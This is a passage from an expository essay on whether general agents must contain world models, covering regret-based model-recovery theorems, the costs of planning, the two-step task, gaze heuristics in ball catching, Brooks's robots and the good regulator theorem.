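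or more, if it also carries out its choice badly. At r = 6 in the door example, m is 0.15, so an agent that picks the worse side one time in five has a regret of at least 0.09. Low regret therefore limits how often an agent can be wrong about a clear bet. It says little about near-even bets, where m is close to zero and even a random choice costs almost nothing. Those bets occur only in a narrow band around the switching point, though. The observer can estimate P by adding up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than r" over all values of r, subtracting a half and dividing by the number of tries.

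The average error over all transitions is at most

t/√n + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/n

where n is the number of tries, δ̄ is the average regret, and t and c depend on how large a margin counts as clear. If that margin is 0.25, t is 1.73 and c is 0.67. With an average regret of 0.02 and 10,000 tries, the first two terms come to about 0.05.

Only the first and last terms shrink as goals get deeper, whereas in Theorem 1 greater depth eventually removes all the error. Some error remains under Nayebi's weaker premise because an agent with an average regret of 0.02 could be perfect on 49 out of 50 transitions and fail completely on the other, and the average alone isn't enough to identify which one.

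In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) take an intermediate approach, allowing the agent to exceed the regret limit on only a small share of randomly drawn tasks. They recover a partial model, which covers the actions that reliably have the intended result in a given state. Their proof assumes that failing at one task doesn't make failure at another more likely. This is a strong assumption, since an agent that misjudges a door will probably fail at many goals that involve it.

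Santiago Cifuentes handles randomness differently in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. He keeps the worst-case limit but requires δ to be below ½. An agent that chooses its first move by coin toss, then carries out that choice well, succeeds at every either-or goal with probability ½. Since the best possible chance of success is at most 1, this agent's failure rate is at most ½, yet its choices reveal nothing about the door. When δ is below ½, randomness makes the recovered model less accurate, but the probabilities can still be estimated.

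A recovered model can predict what an action will lead to, but even a perfect transition function can't, in general, establish what a different action would have led to on the same occasion. Nayebi shows this with two environments in which a hidden coin toss controls two doors. In the first, both doors open on heads and neither opens on tails. In the second, only the left door opens on heads and only the right on tails. Each door opens half the time in both environments, so the transition probabilities are identical. Yet if the left door has just opened, the right one would also have opened in the first environment but not in the second.

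### Agents that can't see the whole state

Cifuentes's version of the theorem holds even when the agent sees nothing. This is odd, because a blind agent may never know where it is.

Cifuentes explains the result by what the goals demand. The robot has no deadline, so after its first move, wandering at random until it has tried the door the required number of times is as good as any other strategy. It has to think only about its first move, and for that it needs to know P and do some arithmetic. The goals also refer to true states, so the robot could succeed without ever finding out that it had. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a completely blind agent could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

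Each of Nayebi's goals for this case is a bet on what the agent will observe if it carries out a given sequence of actions. Suppose the storeroom and the lab look identical to the robot's camera, while the office looks different. The robot has to bet on whether it will see the office after going left, which happens eight times in ten from the lab and never from the storeroom. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish the histories that led it to each room, it must bet the same way in both. Always betting "no" gives a regret of 0.75 in the lab and zero in the storeroom, or 0.375 on average, and no other way of betting does better. A robot with lower average regret must therefore remember something that distinguishes the two rooms. This result concerns the agent's memory, which the theorems for fully visible environments leave open.

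Such bets still don't reveal the exact probabilities, because an agent should bet "yes" whether the chance is 0.6 or 0.9. To estimate the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varies that chance. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and zero regret, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises this limit to 0.15.

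Nayebi concedes that "necessity is task-relative", meaning that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations its goals never test. If none of the robot's tasks depends on which of the two rooms it is in, it can ignore the difference and still have zero regret.

### Do the goals assume the conclusion?

The proof uses goals that nobody would normally give a delivery robot, such as making sure that a door opens at most seven times in ten. A sceptic could say that these goals are really questions about transition probabilities. On this view, the assumption that an agent does well at every goal already implies that it has the answers, and the proof only recovers them.

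The follow-up papers support this description of the goals. Lu and colleagues define a class of goals for which the best possible success rate depends only on one transition probability, and their method relies on these goals. Cifuentes calls the goals in his proof "completely independent from the world, except for the probability" being tested, and Nayebi describes his as diagnostic.

Richens and colleagues point out that the proof needs competence at only n simple composite goals for each transition. Nayebi puts the total for a whole environment on the order of n|A||S|², where n is now the number of tries, |A| the number of actions and |S| the number of states. That is about 180 goals for the three-room floor with ten tries, and about 50,000 for the random environment with 25. Both are tiny fractions of all possible goals, whose number grows doubly exponentially with depth. Richens and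 colleagues say that many other small sets of tasks would probably work as well. They suggest that this might explain how broad abilities emerge in AI systems trained on a limited range of tasks.

Cifuentes shows that the goals can also be much simpler. The goal "at most seven openings in ten tries" covers 968 different orders of success and failure. Each of his goals allows only two sequences, such as the door opening on each of the next r tries or staying shut on each of the next s. If P is 0.7, an optimal robot would rather bet on three openings in a row (0.34) than on one failure (0.30), but would choose one failure over four openings in a row (0.24). Those two choices show that P is between 0.68 and 0.72, a narrower range than the ten-try goals gave. The experiment with 20 states also used goals of this kind.

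Reducing the number of goals answers the complaint that the theorem requires too much of an agent, but not the charge of circularity, because every remaining goal is still about some transition probability. The proof shows how few such goals are needed, but it doesn't show that competence at ordinary tasks would be enough.

The theorem is informative even if the sceptic is right about the goals. It uses success, which outsiders can measure, to derive a numerical limit on error, and it applies to agents that nobody designed to have a model. It also shows that model-free methods cannot produce an agent this general without the agent learning how its environment works. Decisions between uncertain alternatives are also common outside the proof, as when the maintenance robot has to choose between making a repair and searching for an engineer.

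Ordinary decisions usually reveal less, however. The two-move delivery, for instance, showed only that the sticking door opens no more than 55% of the time. An agent could make many such decisions correctly with only a rough idea of which routes are more reliable. Richens and colleagues leave it to future work to identify other sets of tasks that would prove an agent has a world model. Until someone does, a high score on ordinary tasks doesn't establish that an agent meets the theorem's premise.

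Researchers could test an agent on the either-or goals directly if it accepts explicit goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that earlier theorems of this kind treat the agent as a mapping from a known task to a policy, and recover the model by varying the mapping's inputs. If an agent has to work out its task from experience, any information about the environment must be in its memory instead.

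The results of such a test would also depend on the agent's training. If an agent were trained only on the either-or goals, its policy would encode the transition probabilities, but, like the robot with the stored list of answers, it might be unable to use them for anything else. Success at the either-or goals after training on quite different tasks would be better evidence of general knowledge, because the agent couldn't have memorized the answers.

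## The view that agents should mix rules and models according to cost

The agents in those theorems have no deadline, and thinking uses up none of their resources. A real robot that stops in a doorway to work out the best route loses time. The third position in this dispute is that planning is worthwhile only when its benefits outweigh the time and computation it takes, so a capable agent might have a planning model and leave it idle most of the time.

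### Putting a price on thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a decision as the one that maximizes

E[u(result)] − E[cost]

Here u(result) is the value of the outcome, and the cost is what the time and mental resources would have been worth if used for something else. Any decision procedure the brain can execute counts as a heuristic in this account, so elaborate planning is evaluated in the same way as a rule of thumb.

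*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) uses a scale that suits the delivery robot, in which each move takes one unit of time and each step of planning ahead takes another half unit. From the storeroom, the robot's rule of pushing at the sticking door takes 1/0.4, or 2.5 moves on average. A two-step plan finds the route through the lab, which takes only 2.25 moves, but planning adds 1 unit, for a total of 3.25. The robot should therefore follow the rule, even though the plan would find a better route. If the door opened one time in ten, the rule would take 10 moves on average and planning would be much faster. The two methods take the same time when 1/p = 3.25, where p is the chance that the door opens on each push, or about 31%.

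If the robot can remember its plan, it uses the 1 unit for planning only once and saves a quarter of a move on every delivery, so the savings equal the planning effort after four deliveries. Once it has planned, the robot only looks up the stored answer, and someone who started watching then would never see it plan.

This case for simple rules doesn't depend on bias and variance, because the robot's rule wins despite being worse.

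Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, development and learning have mostly solved this problem already, so people can apply the resulting rules without working out the formula before each decision. They describe their approach as a method for building models of the mind, not a finished theory. When a model's predictions fail, researchers using the method revise their assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes, so a good fit after several revisions is only weak evidence that people make the trade-off well. Lieder and Griffiths also cite experiments in which people made it poorly, gathering more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy required for quick visual judgements, such as whether more dots were moving left or right.

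### A task in which planning earned nothing

Much of the evidence on how people mix the two kinds of choice comes from the *two-step task*, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. In one version, a participant chooses between two spaceships. Each flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other 30%. On arrival, the participant chooses between two aliens. Each alien's chance of handing over treasure drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the participant has to keep learning.

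The most informative trials come just after an unusual flight leads to treasure. A model-free learner tends to pick the same spaceship again because that choice was rewarded. A model-based learner tends to switch because the other spaceship goes to that planet more often. Researchers summarize each person's choices with a weight w, which runs from 0 for purely model-free to 1 for purely model-based. Most people show a mixture.

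*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Wouter Kool, Fiery Cushman and Samuel Gershman, 2016) examined whether the model-based learners earn more. In simulations of learners with a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness, w made almost no difference to earnings, because the stakes are too low. If the aliens' chances of giving treasure ranged from 0 to 1, the best alien on one planet would differ from the best on the other by 0.27 on average. The original range is half as wide, so the difference is about 0.13. Choosing the right spaceship raises the chance of reaching the better planet only from 30% to 70%, so on average it earns about 0.05 of a treasure more than choosing the wrong one (0.4 × 0.13). A model-free learner will often choose the right one anyway. An agent's score on this task is therefore almost useless for telling whether it plans, although its choices after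 unusual flights do show this.

Kool and colleagues then looked for changes that would make planning pay, and settled on five:

| Feature | Original task | Changed to |
|---|---|---|
| Range of reward chances | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 to 1 |
| Typical drift per trial | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| Flights to the usual planet | 70% | 100% |
| Aliens on each planet | two | one |
| Reward | treasure or nothing | points equal to the alien's current value |

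Faster drift hurts learners that update their values slowly, and exact points give a planner more information than a single win or loss. The task no longer had unusual flights to distinguish the two kinds of learner, so each trial began with one of two pairs of spaceships that flew to the same planets. Only a model-based learner applies what it learns with one pair to the other.

In the simulations, no single change had much effect. All five together made the link between planning and reward about 230 times as strong, though it started close to zero. Kool and colleagues also analysed data from 381 people who each played 125 trials of one version online. In the original task, they estimated that a purely model-free participant would earn 0.52 treasures per trial and a purely model-based one only 0.002 more. In the new task, the estimates were 0.58 and 1.25 points. The correlation between w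 and earnings was 0.10 in the original task, too small to distinguish from chance, and 0.55 in the new one.

People also planned more in the new task, where the median w was 0.48, compared with 0.27. We would expect this if people weigh the costs and benefits of planning, but Kool and colleagues acknowledge that the predictable flights, or the possibility of losing points, could have caused the change without any such weighing. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* reports that people planned more as a task became more complex, but went back to model-free choice when it was both complex and uncertain.

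Language-model agents can also plan too often. In *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025), a model with 70 billion parameters wrote itself a plan at fixed intervals while it played Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft, or searched a partly hidden network. In both tasks, it did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. In the network search, the agent that planned before every move retraced its steps the most, which suggests that new plans kept replacing old ones before they could help. Frequent planning thus makes an agent less consistent as well as using more computation.

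Paglieri and colleagues also trained a model with 8 billion parameters to decide when to plan. It scored slightly higher in Crafter than the larger model, 0.387 against 0.379, while producing 85% less text. However, only the smaller model had trained on the game, so its choice of when to plan can't fully explain the result. When training penalized written plans more heavily, agents wrote fewer of them and played nearly as well. Paglieri and colleagues suspect that the planning had moved into the network's weights, so a lack of written plans doesn't show that an agent isn't planning.

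### When a model misleads its planner

Even if planning took no time or computation, a planner with a wrong model could still choose worse actions than a rule would.

Suppose the robot knows from long experience how long its usual route takes. It also has a model of ten other routes, each one move slower. The model's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one move. The robot stays on its usual route only if none of the ten looks faster, which has a probability of 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%. The other 82% of the time, it switches to a slower route, and always to the one whose time the model underestimates most. Adding more untried routes makes this worse. The portfolio optimizers that bet several times an investor's wealth on a small error in one estimate had the same problem.

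Errors also build up over the length of a plan. Imagine that a model misplaces 1% of the probability at every step, and that each step can earn at most one unit of reward. A mistake about the first step can spoil the forecast of everything that follows, a mistake about the second can spoil slightly less, and so on. If the model is right about the rewards themselves, a bound from Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, puts the possible error in a value forecast over H steps at

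½ × H × (H − 1) × 0.01

The possible error is 0.01 for two steps, 0.45 for ten and 12.25 for fifty. Doubling the length of a long plan roughly quadruples it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is better in the real environment. The paper proves that when the agent can choose from all policies, including those that act partly at random, any model that distinguishes between policies at all must either rank every pair correctly or reverse at least one. Such a model can't treat some unequal policies as equal without also reversing another pair. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

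Many of these reversals will be too small to matter. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and a reversal counts only if the two policies differ by more than ε both in reality and according to the model. The longest horizon that guarantees no such reversal is then

H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

where δ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any action. The horizon here is the effective one, 1/(1 − γ), for an agent that values each step's reward at γ times the one before. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, it is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times as accurate extends it only to 101. These are worst-case figures, and a particular model could be reliable for much longer.

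A model's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to when an agent should follow it. A tiny error can reverse two options that are nearly equal, while a gross error does no harm if none of the options' values depend on it. Zhu and colleagues propose judging the model one decision at a time. The agent acts on the model's suggestion only if the predicted gain is greater than a bound on the model's error plus an allowance for error in estimating the gain. Otherwise it keeps its original choice. They tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on three tests of using software tools, with a separate world model suggesting changes to its actions. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

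| Test | Agent alone | Always follows the world model | Follows it only above the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 69.1 | 22.5 | 78.1 |
| API-Bank | 65.0 | 66.7 | 98.6 |
| NexusRaven | 56.3 | 63.2 | 98.1 |
| Average | 63.5 | 50.8 | 91.6 |

The suggestions were the same in the last two columns, so the results differ only because of when the agent accepted them. On API-Bank, the world model looks almost useless if the agent always accepts its suggestions, because they spoil about as many actions as they correct.

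Someone who sees such an agent fail may be unable to tell whether the model or the decision procedure caused the failure. Zhu and colleagues prove this with a set of environments in which the agent's behaviour and results look identical, even though all of the loss comes from a poor decision procedure in some and from the model in others. The environments differ only in the results of actions the agent never takes, so an observer must have someone try those actions to find the cause.

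Even a perfect world model doesn't help an agent that can't use it well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that handle images and text try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before committing to them. Apart from the GPT-5 family, most did worse on average with the copy than without it. Some hardly used it, and agents misused about 15% of the predictions. Stronger models have since replaced these, so the result may not hold for current agents.

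### Choosing which method to use

An agent that mixes methods needs a way to choose among them. If the robot had to work out the results of both the rule and the plan before choosing, it would already have done the planning it was trying to avoid. An agent with many simple rules has a similar problem even if it never plans. Lieder and Griffiths accept that a separate heuristic for every situation would demand too much of an agent, partly because selecting among them is hard, and suggest that people may need "heuristics for choosing heuristics".

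One solution is to learn which method works better. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* treats the choice between strategies as a comparison of overall value, which rises with accuracy and falls with time and mental effort. Kool and colleagues likewise suggest that people may store a value for each way of choosing. The robot could keep a running average of the total time each method takes, 2.5 units for the rule and 3.25 for planning, without knowing why the rule is faster. But choosing a method by learned reward is itself model-free, so the robot would be slow to abandon the rule if the sticking door began to jam.

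An agent can react sooner if it tracks how reliable its methods are. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a proposal that control should depend on the relative uncertainty of the habit and planning systems. This would explain why habits take over with practice, because experience makes learned values more certain but doesn't make planning any easier.

Labiosa and Hanna built a selector along these lines for five simulated tasks, such as pushing boxes and moving a robot arm. The rule was a set of four neural networks trained on a planner's solutions to half of the problems in each task. The selector received the networks' uncertainty about the next action, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, along with the same information from its last few decisions, but it had no direct access to the environment. It learned from these inputs, through model-free training, when to use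 the rule and when to call the planner.

The selector beat every fixed strategy in all five tasks. In the box-pushing task, where one bad push can make the goal unreachable, it took 24 units of time on average, against 45 for the best fixed planning strategy and 133 for always using the rule. Without the measure of uncertainty, it took 74. When the researchers added a little randomness to the results of actions, the selector's use of the rule across the tasks rose from about 45% to 70%, mostly because long plans became less useful. The planner always had a perfect model, though, so the experiment doesn't test whether the selector could detect a bad one.

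In three of the tasks, Labiosa and Hanna also let the rule keep learning from the planner's solutions. As the rule improved, the selector called the planner less often and eventually stopped calling it. The finished agents were purely reactive, but they had become competent by learning from a planner with a perfect model.

An agent could also use a model of its situation to choose between the rule and the plan. A robot that knows how often each door opens could switch from the rule to the plan as soon as it heard that the sticking door had jammed. But this robot already has most of what it needs to plan, so following the rule saves it only the search.

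Training can also produce a suitable strategy without anyone building a collection of rules. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) used the language model Claude 2 to generate thousands of realistic prediction problems, such as estimating someone's weight from the calories they eat. For decisions between two options, they generated three kinds of problem, about 7,000 of each, and trained a separate network on each kind. They measured how unevenly the networks weighted the cues using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the weights are equal.

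| Training problems | Gini coefficient | Strategy it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Cues listed in order of importance | 0.34 | deciding on one cue |
| All cues point the same way | 0.07 | equal weights |
| Neither specified | 0.18 | weighted sum |

For comparison, four yes-or-no cues with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 have a coefficient of 0.38, and choosing by their weighted sum always gives the same answer as choosing by the first cue that differs between the options. The first network's strategy was therefore close to take-the-best, and the second's was close to tallying. People given the same kinds of information had used similar strategies in earlier experiments.

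Training did not penalize these networks for computation, and Jagadish and colleagues note that their approach largely ignores limits on attention and memory. The structure of the problems can therefore be enough to explain why such strategies develop, without any pressure to limit computation. But the experiment doesn't solve the selection problem, because the researchers chose which kind of problem each network would train on. A single network trained on all three would have to infer from a few examples which kind it was facing. It would need to know how cues relate to outcomes, but not what its actions lead to, because one comparison doesn't affect the next.

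Whether an agent making sequential decisions needs a world model after all depends on how widely its selector has to succeed. Labiosa and Hanna's selector has no planning model of its own but can use a planner that has one. Its choices can still reveal something about the environment. If a robot correctly prefers the rule in the storeroom when each step of planning costs half a unit, an observer who knows the lab route can infer that the sticking door opens more than 31% of the time.

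She could learn much more by varying the penalty for planning. With a penalty of α per step, planning and following the plan take 2.25 + 2α units, so a robot that always selects the better method switches when this equals 1/p. On the original floor it switches at α = 0.125, so she can infer that p is 0.4. A model of the door can therefore be recovered from any selector that chooses correctly at every penalty, even if the selector is only a list of learned scores, one for each penalty. With a single fixed penalty, choosing correctly requires only knowing whether the door opens more or less often than the break-even rate.

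## Whether control by feedback needs a model

An agent that can watch the results of its actions as they happen may not need to predict them. It can act, check how far it is from where it should be, and correct itself, which engineers call *feedback control*. The usual example is a baseball outfielder running to catch a fly ball. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that players use simple rules to do this. They disagree with Richard Dawkins, who wrote that such a player behaves "as if he had solved a set of differential equations" for the ball's path.

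### How a fielder can reach the ball without predicting it

The simplest of these rules is the *gaze heuristic*, which works once the ball is high in the air. The player fixes her gaze on the ball, starts running, and adjusts her speed to keep the angle of her gaze constant. She can ignore the ball's distance, speed and spin, as well as the wind and air resistance.

To see why this works, let h be the ball's height above her eyes, x the horizontal distance between her and the ball, and α the angle at which she looks up. Then

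tan α = h / x, so x = h / tan α

If α stays constant, x shrinks in proportion to h, so they reach zero together. This is true whatever path the ball takes, provided she can run fast enough to keep α constant.

The rule fails while the ball is rising, because the player would have to back away faster than the ball approached to keep the angle constant. In 1968 Seville Chapman proposed a variant for this case, now called *optical acceleration cancellation*. The player lets the angle grow, but runs so that its tangent grows at a constant rate.

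Chapman's rule comes from what a person standing at the landing point would see. Without air drag, a ball that stays up for T seconds has a height of ½gt(T − t) after t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If its horizontal speed is v, it still has v(T − t) to travel. Seen from the landing point,

tan α = ½gt(T − t) / (v(T − t)) = gt / (2v)

The tangent therefore grows at the constant rate g/(2v). From anywhere else along the ball's line of flight, it doesn't. Suppose a ball travels at 20 metres per second horizontally and lands after 4 seconds, 80 metres away. These are the tangents for three fielders who stand still:

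| Time | 10 m too close | At the landing point | 10 m too far back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.294 | 0.245 | 0.210 |
| 2 s | 0.653 | 0.490 | 0.392 |
| 3 s | 1.470 | 0.735 | 0.490 |

If the tangent speeds up, the ball will land behind the player and she should back up. If it slows down, she should run in. If she keeps tan α equal to ct for some constant c, then x = h/(ct), which again reaches zero when h does. Any value of c will do, so she doesn't need to know g, v or T. An observer could work out from her running which angle she tracks and which way she corrects, but not how strong gravity is.

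On ordinary flights, a fielder who predicts the landing point takes much the same path as one who follows Chapman's rule. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren therefore put 12 college baseball and softball players in virtual reality, where a ball could fly in physically impossible ways. According to Brown University (2010), the players' movements fitted Chapman's rule, but not prediction from a mental model or a rival rule in which the fielder runs so that the ball's image seems to trace a straight line. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) report that fielders follow Chapman's rule even for pop-ups, whose paths can be far from parabolas. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a 2004 study in which dogs chasing a Frisbee similarly kept it at a constant optical angle, as bats, birds and dragonflies do with their prey.

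These rules explain only the running part of the task. *Paradoxical popups* (2008) separates the approach to the ball, which Chapman's rule may explain, from the final phase of catching it.

### Evidence that people also predict

In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays turned his back on a deep fly ball, ran to the fence and caught it over his shoulder. He can't have been tracking its angle while he wasn't looking at it.

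*Gravity as a Strong Prior* (Jörges and López-Moliner, 2017) describes an experiment in orbit that provides better evidence. Astronauts caught a ball that moved down towards their hand at a constant speed of 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 metres per second. On their third day in space, they began their hand movements earlier, relative to the ball's arrival, than they had on Earth. People would do this if they expected the ball to speed up as it fell, even though they could see that it didn't. Partway through the movement, the astronauts reversed the rotation of their forearms, probably because they had seen their mistake, and caught the ball. After 15 days their movements were smoother but still began too early.

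Other work on hand movements is evidence against prediction. *Prospective Control in Catching* reports experiments in which balls took the same time to reach the same place but approached from different angles, and the angle affected how people moved their hands. If people had moved their hands straight to a predicted point, the angle should not have affected the movement.

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, looked for prediction in the running itself. In their model, the player estimates the flight time at launch from what she sees and two things she knows, the strength of gravity g and the ball's diameter s. If the ball's angular size is θ, its distance is s/θ. If its elevation angle is rising at a rate ω, its upward speed is sω/θ. Something that goes up at speed u comes back after 2u/g, so

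T = 2sω / (gθ)

Chapman's rule doesn't use g, so changing gravity should distinguish between the two accounts. A player who predicted the flight time using only Earth's value of g would overestimate it by 10% if gravity were 10% stronger.

Aguado and López-Moliner raised or lowered gravity by 10% in virtual reality and analysed the movements of 11 people over about 900 trials each. Gravity altered the paths people took. The predictive model reproduced the pattern and fit best when it weighted Earth's gravity at 19% and the simulated gravity at 81%. A controller based on Chapman's rule predicted symmetrical effects for balls landing in front of people and behind them, but the paths didn't show this symmetry. Giving the controller extra adjustable parameters didn't help.

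The two accounts predict almost the same paths under normal gravity, so the earlier result for Chapman's rule doesn't contradict this one. The new experiment also tested quite short runs, with every ball landing 3 metres from where the participant started. The player in the predictive model continually revises her estimate of the landing point from what she sees, so she relies on feedback too.

In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) simulated an ideal catcher that had an internal model of the ball's flight, a reaction delay, and blurred vision away from the centre of its gaze. At every step, the catcher planned the rest of its run to get as close as possible to the landing point with little effort and uncertainty, took the first action in that plan, and planned again.

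The simulated catcher first faced balls that flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and landed about 6 metres from where it started, as in an earlier experiment with people. The tangent of the ball's elevation angle grew steadily, as Chapman's rule requires, and the catcher also satisfied three other rules from the literature about as precisely as people had. When a ball flew over its head, too far to reach by running backwards, the catcher turned away, sprinted, and looked back at the ball near the end, breaking all four rules.

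An agent can therefore plan at every step and still look exactly like one that follows a heuristic. The fielding experiments on normal flights don't establish whether players have a planning model. Nor does Belousov and colleagues' result show that they have one, since a player could take the same near-optimal path by watching one angle.

### Brooks's robots

Brooks built robots on the principle that sensing can take the place of a model. Many earlier robots used their sensors to build a description of the room, planned a route through it and then followed the route. If somebody moved a chair in the meantime, the plan was wrong. Brooks argued in "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990) that the world itself is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses the right things often enough does not need to store a description of it.

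Rodney Brooks built his robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and worked without the layers above it. In his first robot, Allen, the lowest layer moved the robot away from nearby objects, the second made it wander, and the third made it head for distant places it could sense. Allen could therefore cross a room and dodge people without storing a map of the room.

Another robot from the laboratory, Jonathan Connell's Herbert, took empty drink cans from people's desks. The part that found cans drove the robot until it faced one, but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to reach when its own sensors showed that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. If somebody put a can straight into the hand, Herbert grasped it and carried on as usual, whereas a robot following a fixed plan might have gone on reaching for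 the can on the desk.

These demonstrations took place in ordinary offices and did not score the robots against ones that planned. They show that useful, goal-directed behaviour is possible without a planning model, but don't show how far the approach extends. In "Today the earwig, tomorrow man?", a 1991 reply to Brooks's "Intelligence without representation", David Kirsh argued that many human activities depend on things nobody can sense at the time, such as what other people will do next. Herbert could not act on a request for the can in a particular office down the corridor.

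Robots from Brooks's laboratory soon included some of what he had left out. Maja Matarić's Toto recorded landmarks and the connections between them, and used this map to find its way back to a chosen landmark. It had no central planner, and the map was spread over its behaviours. Robot vacuum cleaners developed in the same direction. iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded, released the Roomba in 2002. It covered the floor by spiralling, following walls and bouncing off furniture. This cleaned the floor, but the robot went over some parts repeatedly. In 2015 the company introduced a model with a camera and a map, which could clean in straight rows and resume where it had left off after recharging.

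### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* to have proved that good control requires a model. They expected the result to give the study of the brain a theoretical foundation, because a brain that regulates its owner's survival well would have to model its environment.

In their theorem, the system is in some state s, the regulator makes a response r, and the two together determine an outcome z. The best regulator is the one whose outcomes vary least, as measured by their entropy:

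H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

This is zero if the outcome is always the same. The proof assumes that each state occurs with a fixed probability and that the regulator can respond to the state itself, as if it had perfect information.

Suppose the regulator responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall. For example, shifting two outcomes from 60% and 40% to 70% and 30% reduces the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. An optimal regulator's responses to any one state must therefore all lead to the same outcome. Choosing among them at random has no benefit, so the simplest optimal regulator makes just one response to each state. Its behaviour is a function, r = h(s), which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

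A constant function meets that definition. Suppose the wind outside a room can be calm, moderate or strong, and a caretaker can bolt the window or leave it on the latch. A bolted window stays shut in any wind, so a caretaker who always bolts it achieves zero entropy. The mapping from every kind of wind to "bolt" then counts as a model of the wind, though nobody could learn anything about the wind from it. The measure of success is also odd, because a caretaker who left the window open in every storm would have zero entropy too.

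Conant and Ashby also concede that some optimal regulators aren't models even by this definition, and call them unnecessarily complex.

Their objection to feedback is stronger than the theorem. A regulator that responds only to errors must wait for an error, so it can't keep the outcome perfectly constant. Their example is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. If it relied on a sensor in its brain, its blood would have to cool before its body produced more heat. In fact, nerves in its skin detect the cold first, and its brain temperature rises without an initial fall. They conclude that control by error is "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method". This is true if the outcome must not vary at all, but a fielder can be in the wrong place for most of the ball's flight and still catch it.

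### When an agent has to remember its beliefs

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) tries to repair the theorem, first by dropping the assumption that the regulator has perfect information. If the regulator sees only some data about the system, it can use the data to work out how probable each state is. Two sets of data that lead to the same probabilities call for the same response, so the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it had calculated those probabilities. But it need not have calculated them, since a stored list of responses would produce the same behavior.

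In the main repair, the regulator receives data and decides what to store before it learns which task it faces and acts. Wentworth proves that what it stores must be equivalent to its full set of beliefs about the system if it acts optimally, stores as little as possible, and faces a rich enough set of possible tasks. The set of tasks is rich enough if, for any two different beliefs, at least one task has a different best action under each.

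Suppose the delivery robot watches ten tries at the sticking door. Later, when it can't look again, someone offers it a ticket that pays one unit if the door opens on the next try. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten results, but their order doesn't matter, so the robot needs to store at most the number of openings, k. If it initially considers every opening probability equally likely, the ticket is worth (k + 1)/12. When the price is always 0.55, the robot only has to remember whether to buy, which takes one bit. If the price could fall between any two neighbouring ticket values, any two counts lead to different decisions at some price, so the robot must remember k, which determines all its beliefs about the door.

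Limited memory alone doesn't lead to a model. *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks* (2020) used limits on information to train policies for single tasks, including one for a ball-catching robot inspired by the gaze heuristic. Under such a limit, an agent with one task can discard whatever that task doesn't require. In Wentworth's theorem, the agent has to keep its beliefs because it doesn't yet know what it will need them for.

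The theorem covers less if any of the conditions fails. A robot with plenty of memory could store a recording of all ten tries, which contains the necessary information but not as a belief about the door. An agent that can look at the system again once it knows its task may not need to store anything. A fielder can do this if she keeps her eyes on the ball, but Mays couldn't because he had his back to it.

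### Models that an observer supplies

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that every good regulator has a model, in a sense so broad that even a doorstop has one. Their theorem applies to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state are good. The agent is a good regulator if the good combinations include a set that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it.

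The observer can then treat each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every environment state that is still possible given the old belief, the action and the reading.

Suppose a thermostat has two states, on and off, and the room warms by one degree each minute the heater is on and cools by one degree each minute it is off. The thermostat switches off when it reads 22 degrees, switches on at 20 and stays as it is at 21. Once running, it cycles through on at 20, on at 21, off at 22 and off at 21. An observer can treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 21 or 22. If the thermostat is on, the room must be at 21 or 22 a minute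 later. A reading of 21 leaves it on and a reading of 22 turns it off, so the new belief includes the true temperature in both cases.

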